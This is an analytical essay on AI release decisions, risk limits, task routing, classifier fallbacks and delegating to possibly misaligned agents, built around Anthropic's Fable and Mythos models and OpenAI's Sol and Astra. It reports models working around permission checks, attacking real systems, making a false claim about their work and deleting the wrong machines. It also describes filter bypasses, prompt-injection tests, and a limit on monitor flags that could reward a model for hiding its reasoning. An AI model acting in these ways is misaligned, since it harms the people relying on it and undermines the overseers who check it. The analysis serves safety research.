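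### Claude Fable 5.1: from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic went ahead with the release of Fable 5.1 after raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. It rated that risk as very low in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and as "low rather than very low" in the September card for Fable 5.1.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The models had reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. On 4 August, the AI Security Institute reported a fourth incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes it from the first three because the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. In all four, the models ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR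 to investigate the first three independently, which gives METR access to transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information.

Anthropic attributes the new rating to its greater uncertainty after these disclosures. This reasoning is sound, because when a company learns that it understands its models less well than it thought, the highest risk it can't rule out goes up, even if its best guess stays the same.

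Without figures, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how the rating affected the decision. A limit between "very low" and "low" would have stopped the release, but a company could go ahead if its limit was above "low" or if it weighed the benefits against the risk. If, for illustration, "very low" meant a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe and "low" meant 1 in 10,000, the release would need ten times as much benefit to justify it. It would still be justified if the benefit was already a hundred times what "very low" required.

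The risk ratings are easy to confuse. On 25 June Anthropic corrected the summary of its earlier card, which had given the risk as "low" when the detailed section gave it as "very low". The correction did not change the released model.

Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5.1 is easier to defend than the labels suggest. The incidents involved existing models, so the uncertainty applied to them too. Withholding Fable 5.1 would have left customers with Fable 5, so the useful comparison is between the risks of those two models. The defence works only if the new model is no more dangerous in actual use, taking into account any extra work and access that people give it because it is better.

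### Judgement or fixed numbers?

The companies have real reasons to rely on judgement. Some of the harms in their frameworks have never happened, so their rates can't be calculated from past cases. OpenAI also points out that a test shows only the least a model can do, since better tools or instructions may bring out more later. A number fixed in advance can therefore give false reassurance.

Anthropic loosened its first policy after failing to meet some of its precise rules. The policy called for evaluations with a margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict that far ahead with its methods. One round of tests also came three days after the three-month deadline, a delay the company says allowed better work. Anthropic replaced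 the three-month interval with a six-month one and asked for more flexibility in general.

A critic can read the same episode as a warning, because a company missed its own limits, judged the danger minimal and then relaxed those limits without needing anyone's permission. Each step may have been reasonable, just as each small upgrade may be when an organisation compares every new agent only with the last one. In the month the Critical rule first applied, OpenAI, too, announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organises safeguards by stage, from isolated environments during research to protection against misuse and misalignment after release. These safeguards can greatly lower the risk, but a company must still decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

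The case for judgement is stronger for catastrophes that nobody has seen than for behaviour that companies already count. For example, OpenAI could have announced before its simulations that no model may exceed 100 level-3 flags per 100,000 tasks. Sol, with about 135, would have failed, and Astra, with about 63, would have passed. The samples were large enough to support both results, since sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 105 to 170 for Sol's true rate and 43 to 88 for Astra's. However, 100 is easy to pick in hindsight, and a limit on flags would reward a model that hides its reasoning from the monitor. A company with such a limit would therefore also have to test the monitor on each new model, for instance by planting known violations and counting how many it catches.

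## Can the choice be avoided by splitting tasks or users?

Under the rules so far, one configuration handles all 100,000 tasks. An organisation can also run several configurations and divide the tasks among them at random, by type of task, or by user.

### A random split

Suppose the organisation gives 4/9 of its tasks, chosen at random, to B and the other 5/9 to C. The combined results are weighted averages:

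tail rate = 4/9 × 10 + 5/9 × 1 = 5 in 100,000

mean score = 4/9 × 86% + 5/9 × 80% = 82.7%

This split has the same tail rate as D but a higher success rate than D's 81%. It is the point on the straight line from B to C used earlier to show why no weighted sum picks D. An organisation that chose D to meet its risk limit would do better to run B and C side by side, which would complete about 1,700 more tasks a year.

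Splitting also removes the inconsistent trade-offs between successful tasks and catastrophic actions that a limit can imply. As the organisation relaxes its limit from 1 to 10 in 100,000, it can move tasks from C to B a few at a time, and it gains 667 successful tasks for each extra catastrophic action across that whole range.

Splitting tasks at random between two configurations can't raise a weighted score above that of the better one, because the score of a mixture always lies between those of its parts. A split can help if harm rises faster than the number of catastrophic actions, as in the earlier example where n catastrophic actions in a year do as much harm as losing 100 × n² successful tasks. In that example, giving a fifth of the tasks to B and the rest to C is worth about 80,100 successful tasks, compared with 79,800 for C alone and 75,000 for B alone.

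The organisation should split by task rather than by customer. If 4/9 of its customers always got B, those customers would face ten times the risk of the others.

### Routing by risk

A random split does not use what the organisation knows about each task. Suppose that all the catastrophic risk lies in 1% of tasks, such as those involving a production database, and that success rates do not vary by task. A then takes a catastrophic action in 10% of the dangerous tasks and C in 0.1%. A router, a program that assigns each task to a configuration, could send the dangerous 1% to C and everything else to A. The combined system would succeed on 89.9% of tasks and take a catastrophic action in 1 in 100,000, the same rate as C. This combination is better than B, C or D.

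Real routers make mistakes. If this one misses a tenth of the dangerous tasks, A handles 100 of them a year and takes ten catastrophic actions, while C takes 0.9 in the other 900. The tail rate rises to about 1.1 in 10,000, slightly worse than B's:

| Dangerous tasks missed | Expected catastrophic actions a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 4% | 5 |
| 10% | 10.9 |
| 50% | 50.5 |

With a miss rate of 10%, replacing C with a perfect agent would prevent less than one catastrophic action a year. Reducing the miss rate to 4% would prevent about six.

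False alarms do much less harm than missed dangerous tasks. Even if the router wrongly flagged 10% of harmless tasks, the mean score would fall only to 88.9%. Sending a harmless task to C loses an average of 0.1 successful tasks, while sending a dangerous one to A causes an average of about 0.1 catastrophic actions. The router should therefore flag a task whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 1/L, which is 0.2% if L is 500. So the organisation still needs a value for L, or a limit on risk, to decide how sensitive the router should be.

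A router is also easier to test than an agent that rarely fails. If it flags all 75 dangerous tasks in a test, the organisation can be 95% confident that its miss rate is at most 4%. Supporting D's tail rate directly takes about 60,000 clean runs. But the shorter test is informative only if the 75 tasks resemble the dangerous ones that come up in real use, and if the organisation knows how A behaves on those.

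### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies how much to delegate to an AI that may be trying to help or to harm. In its example, a medical treatment is worth 1 if it helps the patient and −1 if it harms them, and no treatment is worth 0. A hospital knows what share of each group of patients would benefit, but not which patients. An AI with more data can tell them apart. An aligned AI treats the patients who would benefit, and a misaligned one treats those who would be harmed.

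The hospital chooses the arrangement with the highest value of:

η × worst-case payoff + (1 − η) × best-case payoff

A more cautious hospital has a higher η, which lies between 0 and 1. The hospital can limit the AI by fixing the share of each group that receives treatment or by restricting the data.

Suppose that 4/9 of a group would benefit from treatment. Without the AI, the hospital treats nobody and gets 0. If it lets an AI with unrestricted data choose 4/9 of the patients, it gets 4/9 in the best case and −4/9 in the worst. Letting the AI choose fewer patients shrinks the gain and the loss equally, so the frontier between best-case and worst-case payoffs is a straight line with a slope of −1. The hospital should therefore rely on the AI fully if η is below 1/2 and not at all if it is above. If a harmful treatment were 500 times as bad as a helpful one is good, this threshold would fall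 to 1/501.

Restricting the data can improve these terms. Suppose the AI can use its data to identify patients who would clearly benefit, but not patients who would clearly be harmed. However it sorts the patients, at least a third of any set it picks would benefit. The hospital lets it choose a sixth of the group. The payoff is 1/6 in the best case, where all of them benefit, and −1/18 in the worst, where only a third do, so the possible gain is now three times the possible loss. With η at 5/8, this arrangement scores 1/36, compared with 0 for ignoring the AI and −1/9 for letting it choose 4/9 of the patients with unrestricted data.

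Partial reliance, in which the hospital uses the AI for some groups only, becomes optimal when groups offer different terms. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with three age groups:

| Age | Share who would benefit | Order in which a more cautious hospital stops using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Over 75 | 1/10 | First |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | Second |
| 18–39 | 4/9 | Last |

The hospital keeps using the AI longest for the age groups in which the share of patients who would benefit is closest to one half. Among the over-75s, no restriction on the data can guarantee that more than a tenth of the treated patients benefit, so a misaligned AI can always do a lot of harm. Among the 18–39s, a restriction can guarantee that as many as 4/9 benefit. With unrestricted data, every group has the same slope, and the hospital uses the AI for all of them or for none.

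For an organisation that uses agents, the model suggests that giving an untrusted agent fewer tasks limits the damage but doesn't improve the trade-off between benefit and risk, while restricting what the agent can see may improve it. The model is deliberately extreme, since its misaligned AI knows everything and does as much harm as it can, whereas A's failures look more like recklessness. It also covers a single decision, so the hospital cannot learn from results, and it assumes that the hospital knows how much the data could reveal. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion for less extreme cases, finding that trusting an AI with every decision requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating particular kinds of task can be rational even if the AI is moderately misaligned.

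### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic splits both tasks and users with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. Fable's filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy its abilities into a rival model. Anthropic tells users whenever Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how developers can set up the same fallback in their own products.

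Vetted users get fewer filters, and their field determines which ones are removed. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry filters for selected biologists but keep the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division for the current models, and organisations can apply for Mythos through separate programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. OpenAI also divides users by trust, limiting who can use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions.

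These splits address misuse more than accidents. A weaker model gives an attacker less help, but it may be no more careful with a database. Vetting screens out people with bad intentions, but it doesn't stop an honest user's agent from deleting the wrong files.

Anthropic reported at launch that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers saw higher rates on harder material. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news report from June 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. The filters were meant to catch some of these requests, so these figures are not false-alarm rates. Still, many users would seldom notice the filters, while a biologist would rarely get an answer from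 Fable.

Many of the false alarms were intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the filters block although they are probably harmless. The reasoning is the same as for flagging any task whose chance of being dangerous exceeds 1/L. The margin grew after Amazon researchers got past the filters and had Fable identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops their technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more routine coding and debugging. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 and other weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so blocking this behaviour probably prevented little harm.

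Better filters can reduce false alarms without reducing the safety margin. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten set of rules and a retrained filter cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

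Another approach is to check requests in two stages. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how Claude Opus 5 does this for cybersecurity, with a small detector that reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second check. Opus 5 falls back less often than Fable 5. Two stages reduce false alarms but can miss more dangerous requests. Suppose each stage wrongly flags 10% of harmless requests and misses 5% of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent. Together they wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests but miss almost 10% of dangerous ones.

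Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a critical commentary from launch day, calls the filters "quite sensitive" but accepts that Anthropic is entitled to use them. Its main complaint is that Anthropic planned to make Fable less effective on requests about building advanced AI models without telling the user. Two days later, the company replaced this with a visible filter. The complaint was also justified on practical grounds, because users who don't know they received a weaker answer have no reason to check it more carefully or go elsewhere.

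### When the fallback is the weak point

False alarms also lower Fable's mean score. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the developer paddo (2026), compares Anthropic's results for the 5.1 versions on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 technical tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although none of the tasks was about cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes the gap to an earlier, less precise version of the filters, so it may be smaller for current users.

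The fallback can also make a system less safe. In one of Anthropic's tests, attackers tried to take control of the agent through material it read. The filters sent 64% of requests to a fallback model, and all the successful attacks came from those requests, with none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. As paddo points out, the riskiest-looking requests went to a model with weaker defences. The comparison exaggerates the gap between the models, because the filters had removed the most suspicious requests from Fable's share. But Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks was slightly less aligned overall than Mythos 5.1 alone, since the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

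A router therefore needs to send each task to a configuration that is safer for that task's particular danger. Opus 4.8 is a sensible choice for keeping advanced hacking skills away from criminals but a poor one for resisting hidden instructions. In the running example, C is safer than A on every dangerous task by assumption.

### Can the cost of safety fall on under 1% of tasks?

Careful agents may also cost more to run. Ozzie Gooen (2026) argues in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that this need not put a cautious company at a disadvantage. The usual objection is that competitors with cheaper, less safe systems will undercut it. Gooen replies that the company can reserve expensive safeguards for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If a share s of tasks costs k times as much as usual, the total cost is multiplied by:

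1 + s × (k − 1)

Making 0.1% of tasks 100 times as expensive raises the total cost by about 10%, as Gooen says. At 1% of tasks, the total doubles, and at 5% it rises about sixfold. These shares must include the router's false alarms, so if 0.1% of tasks are dangerous but the router also flags 1% of the harmless ones, the total still doubles. Fable's early trigger rates suggest that keeping the flagged share below 1% is difficult, although Anthropic was guarding against misuse and its fallback model is not especially expensive.

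Gooen suggests two ways to limit the expensive treatment to a few tasks. One is to identify critical tasks in advance, such as moving a large company's database. The other is to design the work so that danger arises in only a few places, as companies do by letting a few trusted employees use the bank account and making everyone else submit requests. Gooen also expects customers to choose a much more expensive, robust agent for some of their most important work. That is plausible when the customer would bear the loss, but less so when it would fall on others.

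The argument fails if risk is spread widely, as Gooen acknowledges. If every task were equally dangerous, sending 1% of them to C would reduce A's catastrophic actions from 100 a year to 99. Attackers can also spread the risk by dividing a dangerous job into harmless-looking parts. In tests that paddo describes, the security firm Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours trying to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and failed. It got four working exploits when it also used a second, weaker model.

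### When danger appears midway

A router that reads only the opening request can't detect a danger that arises later. For example, the request that led GPT-5.6 Sol to delete the wrong virtual machines was routine. Anthropic likewise reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around permission checks to try to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. If half of the dangerous tasks look ordinary at the start, even an otherwise perfect router misses that half, which leaves about 50 catastrophic actions a year in the running example.

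The organisation could keep checking for danger during the task and hand the work over to C when it finds any. But C would inherit an unfinished job and perhaps the mistakes that made it dangerous. The handover also has to happen before the damage, which leaves little time when a single command can delete a database.

Routing by permission, which is close to Gooen's second suggestion, is more reliable. A does the ordinary work but cannot delete anything important, and any such deletion has to go through C. Nobody has to predict which tasks will turn dangerous, because the switch happens when the agent needs the permission. This works only if A cannot get around the restriction, as Sol often tried to do in OpenAI's tests. It also doesn't help with harm that needs no special permission. For example, Sol made its false claim about a verified equation using only the ability to edit the document,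 which it needed for the job.
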